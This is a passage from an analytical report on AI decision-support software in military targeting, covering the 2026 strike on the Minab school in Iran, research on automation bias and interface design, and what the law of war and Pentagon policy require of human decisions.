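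None of this measures how carefully anyone reviewed the Iranian targets. Staff vet many planned targets long before a war and may do only a final check on the day of the strike. If 20 analysts had spent 20 eight-hour days on the list beforehand, each target would have received more than three hours of review on average. The same strike rate could follow that much review or almost none. An average can also hide large differences between targets, since staff may have studied some radar sites for months and barely examined late additions.

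Other figures would reveal more about the quality of review:

- the age of the newest image and report in each file when a commander approved it
- how many files staff re-verified in the weeks before the strike, and how many warnings they overrode
- how long each reviewer had the file open
- how many proposals reviewers sent back, for what reason, and what later evidence showed about those they approved

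Software that logs each change to a target could supply several of these. Officials have published none of them for the Iran campaign, but they have described in some detail how one target was handled.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave the fullest account of how this happened, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). They said that smaller errors had accumulated, starting with a database record that was years out of date.

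| Date | What satellite images and records showed |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and a Revolutionary Guard base were in one compound |
| 2016–2017 | A fence, walls and a separate entrance divided the school from the base |
| 2018 | The school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst noted the changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database |
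| December 2025 | Dozens of people appeared to be playing in the school yard |
| February 2026 | The main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility |

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018. The imagery may have been older or less clear than reported, or the officials may have looked at a school and not recognised it.

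The record was known to be out of date. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting platform had carried warnings that some Iranian records were old and needed re-verification. According to Antena 3's account of the *CNN* report, a senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it could join the strike list. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) recounts that commanders set the warnings aside to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and high-threat targets first and had not reached every fixed site when the bombing began.

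This order of work made some sense, because a missile launcher can move overnight and can kill American troops. But a building's use can change even though its location doesn't, and a priority list based on movement and threat wouldn't reflect that change.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, whose job was to look for civilians. The team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. The officials told Bloomberg that such a review was not mandatory but had become routine, and that it was unclear whether one would have led to a warning.

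### What the UN mission found

On 17 September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It also found that the school building was the intended point of impact (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). If so, the missiles hit their intended target, and the mistake was in choosing it.

According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said the United States had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This reason for the choice is missing from the officials' accounts. Both accounts could be true, because a report of a commander would seem more plausible at a building listed as a Guard facility. But if the United States had new intelligence about a commander, the strike was not just the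 automatic result of an old record.

The mission interviewed 73 witnesses for its wider report on Iran and used satellite images, but it had no access to the country, its chair told the Human Rights Council (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). The US government did not answer the mission's three letters (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission's findings about the building are therefore easier to check than its account of what American officers believed. The State Department rejected the report. The lawyer Gabor Rona, who is more sympathetic, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case (Rona, *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026).

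By late September the Pentagon had still not published its own investigation, which officials said had been almost complete for months. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, acknowledged in May that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile, but the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

### How many people died

Some reports give Iranian state media's figure of 168 as the total, while others give it as the number of children, with 14 teachers in addition. Minab's prosecutor later listed 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev. Defense One gives a figure of 175. The counts of 156 and 157 are more credible than the larger early claims because they are close to each other and include breakdowns of the victims, but the US government has confirmed no total.

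Many reports call the school a girls' school, but according to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*, the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls. This breakdown is relevant to an objection raised in March by a commentator in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), who doubted the toll partly because she had heard that 65 boys had died at a school for girls.

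### Maven's part, and Claude's

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg say that Maven did handle this target. The site went into the software with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. It is unclear from their account whether an algorithm or a staff member recommended it. Work on target lists took several minutes with Maven, down from hours in earlier conflicts.

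They also say that some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which would be an error of omission. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

Bloomberg's sources describe staff waiting for a warning, while CNN's describe commanders overriding one. The two groups may have been looking at different screens. If a senior officer waived the warning before the target joined the list, the people who later opened the entry in Maven could have seen no sign of a problem. No published account confirms this, but it would explain both stories. It would also mean that an interface had shown the warning to the officer but not to the people who opened the entry later.

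It is not known what part, if any, Claude played in this strike. In the Georgia Tech article, a scholar and former naval intelligence officer writes that Claude helps planners decide on targets and priorities, but this describes its general use. The officials' accounts of the investigation do not connect Claude with the school.

### Model error, old record or haste?

The case for a model error is the weakest. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in Minab. But a Tomahawk flies to coordinates chosen in advance, and officers at Central Command created them from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report cited by Middle East Eye. The wrong classification also existed long before Maven received it. An algorithm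 may have moved the school up the list, but no public evidence establishes that one did.

The error depended on the old record. If the 2019 note had reached the main database, the site would probably never have become a target, however fast the campaign moved. The note stayed in the wrong system for almost seven years, which the campaign's speed can't explain.

The warnings CNN reported weaken the once reasonable argument that a slow process would have trusted the same record and hit the same building. A commander with more time could have ordered the re-verification that the software called for, and an analyst with a recent image would have had a good chance of noticing a playground. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that two of CNN's sources said the decision to skip re-verification contributed directly to the strike.

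Routine may have made the warnings easy to skip. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, so a commander may have seen the same alert on many targets. The alert would have marked a file as old whether the target was a school or a radar station that had not changed since 2013. The Wharton participants followed a machine's wrong answers even without a time limit, so haste isn't the only reason people accept its output.

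Most likely, the old record created the mistake and the rush removed the best chance to catch it. Overreliance on Maven may have contributed, but the evidence for that is thinner, because the officials could not say why staff expected the software to find such problems. Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may want to blame the staff cuts or the software. Palantir has an interest in blaming the data.

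After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies.

### Do more lawful targets weaken restraint?

Better checks would address mistakes like Minab, but Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany are concerned about lawful targets. The law of war permits attacks on such targets but never requires an army to strike them all. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and process any more targets, a limit that software removes.

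Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If each strike were expected to kill one civilian, and the target's value made that lawful, an army that struck every target would kill about 100 civilians a year using the human team and more than 18,000 using the AI system. Every strike would still be lawful, because the law weighs civilian harm separately for each attack.

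One remedy they consider is to presume a strike illegal if the software helped produce it and civilian harm would exceed a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky accepts that "high value" is hard to define and that strict limits might encourage defenders to hide among civilians.

Faster tools could give people more time for careful judgement. Drew Cukor estimated that his people used to spend all but about 14 minutes of an eight-hour day gathering data. If software cut that work to half the day, they would have four hours for analysis.

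Both arguments depend on what commanders do with the time they save. Each target can get more attention if the number of targets stays the same, but the extra time disappears if targets increase or staff are cut. If a staff of 2,000, about the size of the 2003 targeting operation, worked around the clock on 1,000 targets in a day, it would have 48 hours of labour for each target. A staff of 20, as in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises, would have 29 minutes. Software would have to do a great deal of reliable checking to make up the difference.

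The Iran campaign supports the restraint argument more than it supports the reply. Maven cut hours of work to minutes, but commanders still waived warnings, left records unverified and did without a civilian-harm review. The war in Gaza also supports the restraint argument, since Israel attacked more than 400 targets a day in the first five weeks.

Neither war proves that the software caused the heavier bombing. In Iran, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and commanders without Maven might have tried to meet that demand with a larger staff or even less checking. Shereshevsky presents the argument as theory and leaves open whether armies in such bitter conflicts would destroy much less without these systems. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar campaigns with and without the software and know how many lawful targets each army found but chose not to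 strike.

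## Which design and training measures improve judgement?

Designers and trainers can influence whether a reviewer notices a wrong target, such as the school at Minab, by changing what the screen shows, in what order, and how operators learn to use it. Whether an army should strike every lawful target it finds remains a question for commanders and lawyers. Many proposed changes add friction, meaning deliberate extra effort or delay before a person can act. Most tests used students, online volunteers or medical staff, so they are better evidence of how people treat advice than of how officers would treat a target.

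### Deciding before the machine does

Cognitive forcing designs make the user think before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty conclusion. A targeting screen could hide the model's label until the analyst has looked at the image and recorded a judgement. This would stop the analyst from anchoring on the label.

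The best-known test is in *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They showed 199 American adults pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. It was right 75 percent of the time. In the other cases it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in the picture, much as detection software might fail to mark a launcher in an image.

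In some conditions the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the three forcing conditions, people saw it only after they clicked a button, gave their own answer, or waited 30 seconds.

| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
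| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded judgement to a short wait.

Forcing also did not raise overall accuracy. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with an explanation and 67 percent with forcing. This gap is a rough estimate and may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would raise average accuracy only where the AI is wrong more than about 20 percent of the time. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if approving a wrong target does more harm than rejecting a valid one.

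When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. An armed force that chose its software based on operators' preferences might therefore pick the wrong design. Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. They improved on both parts of the task, while the rest improved at finding the ingredient but not significantly at also choosing the best replacement.

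Later studies are mixed on whether people should form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one, people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were more likely to go along with its errors. In a medical study, seeing the AI's answer first improved diagnosis but also made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who answered first sometimes stuck to their answer, or trusted the AI too much once it had agreed with them. An analyst who has recorded a vehicle as a launcher could likewise resist a correct warning that it is a fuel truck.

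Cognitive forcing, such as asking people to record their own judgement before they see the system's advice, may make automation bias worse, according to work cited in *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models. Having targeting staff record a judgement first is worth testing, but the evidence is too uneven to assume that it will work.

### Why an explanation can mislead

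An officer can't question a label that comes without reasons. An explanation feature can supply them, for example, by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the model. If the reasons are bad, the officer should be able to see that and reject the advice.

An explanation can accurately show why a model chose a label even when the label is wrong. Suppose a model labels a water tanker as a missile launcher because it detected a long cylinder on a heavy chassis. If the display highlights the cylinder, an officer who knows that launchers carry long cylinders may take the highlight as confirmation and never look at the hose at the back.

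Romeo and Conti describe a similar result in a study of radiologists who read mammograms with heatmaps. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right, and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. The overall differences between the groups were not significant, so this is weak evidence on its own, but other studies in the review found similar problems. Complex explanations overloaded people, very simple ones left them most vulnerable to wrong advice, and offering several formats didn't help them find errors.

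Explanations can improve judgement when they make the advice easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. An officer can compare two dated photographs of a building in seconds, but has no practical way to check a list of 40 weighted features from a man's phone records, even though the list may be a more complete explanation.

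*Black Box Warfare* found that explanations made Israeli personnel less averse to machine recommendations, which could be an improvement or a new danger. The hypothetical figures below show why. They assume a system that proposes 100 targets, of which 80 are sound and 20 are wrong.

| | Sound targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Total approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
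| No explanation | 56 | 8 | 64 | 12.5% |
| Explanation that officers can check | 72 | 4 | 76 | 5% |
| Explanation that is merely persuasive | 64 | 12 | 76 | 16% |

Both explanations raise approvals from 64 to 76, but one halves the number of wrong strikes and the other increases it by half. This difference would not show up in a study that recorded only approvals.

### Showing the evidence and the case against

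A target's entry could list each source with its date, the person who last confirmed it and any conflicting report. This would address failures like those at Minab, where the main record was years out of date, and in Uruzgan, where a pilot's interpretation reached the ground commander as if it were an observation. The ICRC similarly recommends that users be able to check an output against another source.

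In a study of recruitment dashboards reviewed by Romeo and Conti, highly aggregated displays led people to check less, but their decisions did not get worse. Adding detail may therefore lead reviewers to check more without making them more accurate. Reviewers also need time to read the detail, and staff need time to keep its dates correct. Warnings should be specific, because "Identification nine years old, new fence since then" gives the officer more reason to stop than "record may be out of date".

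Showing the alternatives that the software rejected addresses Talbert's triage trap, in which a commander can't consider options the software has removed. The screen might show the next two candidates and why they ranked lower, along with the option of watching for another day. However, the same software selects which alternatives to show. If it shows two obviously poor ones, its recommendation may look better than it is.

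The screen could also present the case against a strike. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had students with firm views on capital punishment read studies with conflicting results. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce bias. Bias fell when the students asked themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its result had been the opposite. A reviewer could similarly ask what the same photograph would suggest if the target were labelled a clinic.

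Palantir's new Maven feature, which looks for reasons to disqualify a target, automates part of this. It can find only objections in the data it searches, so a search of the main targeting database alone would have missed the 2019 note about the school at Minab.

The wording of advice also affects judgement. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it gave its advice as a descriptive flag, their decisions stayed unbiased. By analogy, an officer may judge more freely when told "two vehicles with long tubes" than when told "strike with artillery". But officers may also find it easy to ignore a correct flag, so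 a military test would need to measure how they respond to both correct and incorrect flags.

### Showing uncertainty

With a calibrated score, about 80 of every 100 labels scored at 80 percent are correct. This would help an officer decide which labels to examine closely. The score adds little reading time, but calibrating it requires checking whether many past labels were correct, which armed forces often can't do in a war.

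Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. In one of Buçinca's explanation conditions, people also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and they did no better than people who saw the explanation alone. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people trust an AI more appropriately but did not by themselves improve the accuracy of decisions people made with the AI. An officer who learns that a label is doubtful still needs other evidence to decide what the object is.

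### Delays and second reviewers

A system could impose a delay when the collateral damage estimate is high. In Buçinca's study, the 30-second wait came before the advice, so people had time to study the picture on their own, but a countdown on the "approve" button would come after the officer had already read the label. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which making people pause before responding did not stop them from missing rare targets.

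Delay helps more when staff use it to gather evidence. The ICRC notes that armed forces already recognise "tactical patience", or slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. An officer may learn nothing from looking at the same photograph for another minute, but another hour of drone video might show children leaving the building.

The evidence on second reviewers is also mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second person reduced the misses caused by rarity and another in which it did not help, and they warn that the practice may be too expensive. A second reviewer is most likely to help if they examine the evidence without seeing the first decision. If each check takes five minutes, a second review of 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, while a second review of only the 100 with the highest estimates would take about eight.

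### Seeded false targets

Airports test baggage screeners during ordinary work by projecting pictures of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. A targeting system could similarly insert a few files with known mistakes, such as a clinic still labelled as a military site, and record how many the reviewers reject.

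Becker and colleagues tested the method on 102 students who searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only one in ten of the 250 real screens contained a T. Adding 50 test screens with feedback significantly raised the share of Ts students found on the real screens. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent, and students searched about 8 percent longer before deciding no T was there.

In later experiments, the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the test items. It seemed to come from making the targets feel more common, not from the feedback. Planting outdated records in files might therefore help officers notice other outdated records but not decoys. At the students' ratio of one test item to five real ones, 1,000 targets would need 200 test items, adding about 17 hours of work at five minutes each. Using fewer would take less time but might measure vigilance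 without improving it.

A reviewer who rejects 16 of 20 planted false files has a catch rate of 80 percent, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. A reviewer who rejects everything would score 100 percent, so the test must also include targets known to be sound. The software must also make it impossible for a planted file to become a real order, which is a reason to begin testing in exercises.

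*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for people who review AI-written software, also suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. If a reviewer has seen enough cases from a system with a known error rate and has never overruled it, they are probably not reviewing it.

### What training can do

Operators can experience a system's failures in training before they use it in war. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to use a diagnostic aid in an industrial simulation. Those who had experienced its rare failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The researchers concluded that such training reduces the risk of accepting a wrong diagnosis but may not remove it.

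The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses also matters. In a study reviewed by Romeo and Conti, people who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Trainees need to learn both where the system works and where it fails, because a course that showed only failures might produce officers who ignore a correct no-strike warning.

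General instruction is less promising. *Receiving Information on Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services* reports that basic information about machine-learning aids increased psychiatric staff's trust in them, which does not necessarily mean their judgement improved. Among the studies in Romeo and Conti's review, telling people about possible AI errors made them check more, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. Feedback meant to calibrate people's trust didn't help either.

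Knowledge of the subject seems to partly protect people from wrong AI advice. In one study in the review, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that airport screeners need repeated training to maintain their skill at detecting threats. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular practice without the machine, which would also show whether a reviewer can still do the task.

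Wood and Rebera argue that armed forces should train practical judgement and character, because a good officer may choose to spare a lawful target. Such training covers decisions that no accuracy score would, but its effect is hard to test because experienced officers may disagree about which lawful targets to spare.

The comparison between West Point cadets and young civilians can't isolate the effect of training, because the cadets weren't randomly assigned to it and the two groups differed in other ways. The Army could learn more by randomly assigning soldiers to versions of its eight-hour Maven course with or without realistic system failures, then testing some months later how each group responds to correct and incorrect advice.

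### One target, two screens

In this invented example, staff identify a building on the edge of a town as a command post and propose striking it. The times are guesses at how much longer a trained officer would take with each change.

| Before | After | Purpose | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label appears with the photograph | The photograph and reports come first, and the officer records "military", "civilian" or "can't tell" | Prevents anchoring on the label | 40 seconds |
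| "Command post, 92% match" | "Antennas and guards at the gate. In towns, 7 in 10 such flags were right" | Describes the evidence and gives the system's record in similar places | 10 seconds |
| No sources or dates | "Image 6 days old. Identification 5 years old. A report last month calls it a clinic" | Reveals old and conflicting evidence | 20 seconds |
| Only this target | "Other possible uses: clinic, police post. Other options: watch for 24 hours" | Gives the case against and an alternative | 25 seconds |
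| "Civilian deaths: 4" | "Civilian deaths: 0 to 15, most likely 4. Nobody has counted the people inside" | Shows how uncertain the estimate is | 5 seconds |
| One click to approve, five to question | Two clicks and a short reason for either | Stops approval from being the easiest response | 10 seconds |
| One reviewer | A second reviewer, who can't see the first decision, if the estimate's upper end exceeds 10 | Adds an independent check | 5 minutes of another person's time |

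An officer using the old screen has little reason to hesitate. On the new one, the same officer might record "can't tell", notice last month's report and order a day's surveillance. If the building really is a command post, that delay could let the people inside leave before a sound strike. A fair test would show officers some buildings that are command posts and some that aren't, then count both mistaken strikes and delays to sound ones.

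The changes add 110 seconds to each file. For 1,000 targets, with one in ten going to a second reviewer, this comes to about 39 hours of work, or just under two hours each for a staff of 20. But a commander who must personally approve 1,000 targets a day has 86 seconds for each. Adding 110 seconds would reduce the number to about 440 a day, so the armed force would have to delegate more approvals or strike fewer targets.

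### When there is no time

Commanders can object that friction causes deaths when a threat is imminent. Suppose the extra 110 seconds allow one launcher in 20 to fire, and each launch kills four soldiers on average. The delay then causes an average of 0.2 deaths per decision. If the extra checks prevent one mistaken strike in every 100 decisions, and such a strike would kill 10 civilians, they save an average of only 0.1 lives per decision.

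Whether the checks are worth the delay depends on the target. In a crowded district where a mistake would kill 40 civilians, the same checks would save 0.4 lives per decision and justify the delay. A building can't drive away or fire, so delay often does little harm. Friction can therefore vary with urgency and expected harm. For an incoming missile, the screen might show only the age of the evidence and any conflict in it, with no extra clicks. For a building on a planned target list, it could require every step. Wood and Rebera's view of judgement as a finite resource also supports saving the most demanding checks for the cases that need them.

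Buçinca and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which software uses the strongest forcing only where it predicts a large benefit, based partly on the AI's uncertainty. For targeting, that uncertainty would not be enough. At Minab the danger was an old record, and a model that relied on the record could have had little uncertainty. The age of the evidence and the number of people at risk should also trigger the extra steps.

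Removing friction also makes people depend more on the machine. In a study that Romeo and Conti describe, the AI's suggestion influenced people more strongly when they had less time for their final decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that when a competent reviewer would need more time than is available, the action should fall under limits that people set beforehand instead of going into an approval queue. In air defence, this would mean deciding in advance where and at what the system may fire, instead of relying on an officer's two-second approval.

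People can also use urgency as an excuse to skip checks. In Uruzgan, a precautionary request for helicopters reached their crews as an emergency. At Minab, commanders reportedly waived warnings about old records to save time, although the site was a school building, which could not move. The software could require anyone who skips a check to record the threat that justified doing so, and a reviewer outside the command could later compare those reasons with the sensor data.

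## What do law and military policy require of the human decision?

Software can record why an officer skipped a check, and the law of war (international humanitarian law) provides a standard for judging whether the reason was good enough. It sets duties for the people who plan, approve and carry out an attack, whatever tools they use. Military policies and political declarations also regulate the tools, although some of the most important rules cover weapons but not the software that proposes targets.

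### Three duties

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the three duties that matter most when an officer approves a strike. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would offer a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. An officer has to know what people use the building for now, which an old record can't establish. If doubt remains about whether a school or a home serves a military purpose, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it doesn't. The protocol doesn't specify a percentage of doubt that triggers this presumption, so a 92 percent match can't settle the question by itself.

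*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Software can forecast civilian deaths, but there is no common unit for weighing four deaths against a destroyed radio mast.

*Precautions* require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to verify therefore continues after someone clicks "approve".

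The ICRC adds that an officer who relies on a single output from a decision support system to judge whether a target is lawful is unlikely to meet these obligations. The same duties can be a reason to use the software, because commanders must assess the information available to them and a computer can search more of it than their staff could read.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge a proportionality decision by asking what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions, in good faith and with the information known at the time, so a commander can be wrong without breaking the law. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asking what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

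This standard makes the interface legally important. Suppose two officers approve strikes on buildings that turn out to be clinics. The first officer's screen gave no date for the building's identification, while the second officer dismissed an on-screen warning that the identification was nine years old. The first officer may have acted reasonably, although the people who left out the date may have failed in their own duties. The second officer's decision is much harder to justify. An armed force could protect its officers from blame by showing them fewer warnings, but that would conflict with its duty to verify targets.

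In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025) argues that decision support strains the standard. Western armed forces divide targeting into six phases, and the software may estimate casualties in the third, before the commander decides in the fourth. Dorsey warns that the commander may anchor on this estimate even if newer information contradicts it. Commanders who repeatedly follow the software may also lose the skill of making the assessment themselves.

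More broadly, she worries that numbers will replace judgement. Her example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. One Israeli operator told +972 that a strike could kill up to 20 civilians without special permission when the target was someone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two.

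A hypothetical policy might require a more senior officer to approve any strike expected to kill 10 or more civilians. A strike on a low-ranking fighter at home, with nine expected civilian deaths, would not need that approval, but a reasonable commander could find nine deaths excessive for so small a military advantage. A strike on a headquarters, with 11 expected civilian deaths, would go to the senior officer, who might lawfully approve it. The cut-off determines who must approve a strike, so an officer who reads "below 10" as "lawful" has not judged whether the expected deaths are excessive relative to the military advantage. Software that shows the estimate beside the cut-off could make this mistake more likely.

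Dorsey acknowledges that cut-off values are part of an older trend, so AI did not create the problem. She reports no experiment in which commanders anchored on a casualty estimate, and she overstates one contrast when she writes that data processing leaves no room for uncertainty. Machine-learning systems work with probabilities, as the ICRC explains, and a screen can show a range, although a commander still can't determine from that range how many deaths the advantage would justify.

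The standard of reasonable conduct could also shift over time. If most competent commanders come to follow the software, following it may begin to seem reasonable, even where a careful officer would once have asked for another photograph.

### Is existing law enough?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in April 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions". The argument that existing law suffices has merit, because the duty to verify a target applies whether an analyst or an algorithm proposed it. An officer who approves a target without looking cannot use the newness of the software as an excuse. Rules written for one generation of AI may also be out of date by the next.

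However, the law has few rules on how to organise the decision. According to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), it holds commanders responsible but places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain armed forces may use AI. Armed forces themselves decide how many minutes a reviewer gets and what the screen shows. Hegseth's statement identifies who makes the decision but sets no standard for how well they must make it.

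Human Rights Watch (2026) wants states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have agreed on rules. A broad reading of "basis" would end most of Maven's targeting work, while a narrow one would allow it wherever an analyst has confirmed the target from another source. The narrow reading is close to what the ICRC already derives from existing law. The two organisations therefore disagree less about whether the law applies than about whether armed forces will follow it without more detailed instructions.

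### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Their interfaces must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also requires training and realistic testing, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

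In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not reach software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. In their view, officials have paid these systems little attention because they assume a system that only advises preserves human judgement. Like Talbert, they object that the software narrows the options before the human decides.

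The gap has a partial exception for software built into a weapon. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing possible targets to an operator and prioritising them, so it covers a missile battery with that software built in. A command platform such as Maven serves many units and is not part of any single weapon, so it seems to fall outside the definition. The requirement for an understandable interface would then apply to the console used to fire the missile but not to the screen used to choose the target.

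Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that the framework "absolutely needs updating" (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, 2026). His examples were sea mines and missile interceptors, so the update he has in mind may not cover decision support. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons", the directive's central term, means and favours updating the definitions.

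### International and allied texts

Other texts cover decision support more clearly but have less force.

| Text | Does it cover decision support? | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Yes | Training that helps users understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias; documentation that defence staff can audit | Voluntary |
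| Draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons (November 2024) | No, if a person must approve each attack | Its definition covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention | Under negotiation |
| UK policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) | Yes | Clear human responsibility; design that helps the relevant people understand a system's outputs | National policy |
| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | Yes | Accountability, explainability, traceability and reduction of bias | Commitment by members |
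| ICRC recommendations | Yes | Outputs that users can challenge and check against another source; time to deliberate | Advice |

The United States launched the Political Declaration, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It names automation bias and prescribes training as the remedy. General instruction about AI had little effect in several of the studies described earlier, so a state could comply with this clause by offering a short course that doesn't reduce the bias.

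The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons since 2013. The group was still meeting in September 2026, when Human Rights Watch addressed it. A separate process began in December 2024 with a General Assembly resolution on military AI in general, and states discussed the subject in June 2026. That process could address decision support, but discussions between states create no duties for an officer.

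The Netherlands set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in 2023. In its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, the commission urges states to build legal and ethical requirements into systems from the start. It can advise governments but not bind them. Dorsey wrote her paper for the commission's series of expert notes, which do not represent the commission's view.

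NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so its AI principles can now be tested in practice. One of them, traceability, could mean that an officer can open the original image behind a label, or only that engineers can work out months later how the system produced the label. The principle doesn't specify which, but only the first would help the officer before a strike.

### Oversight in the United States

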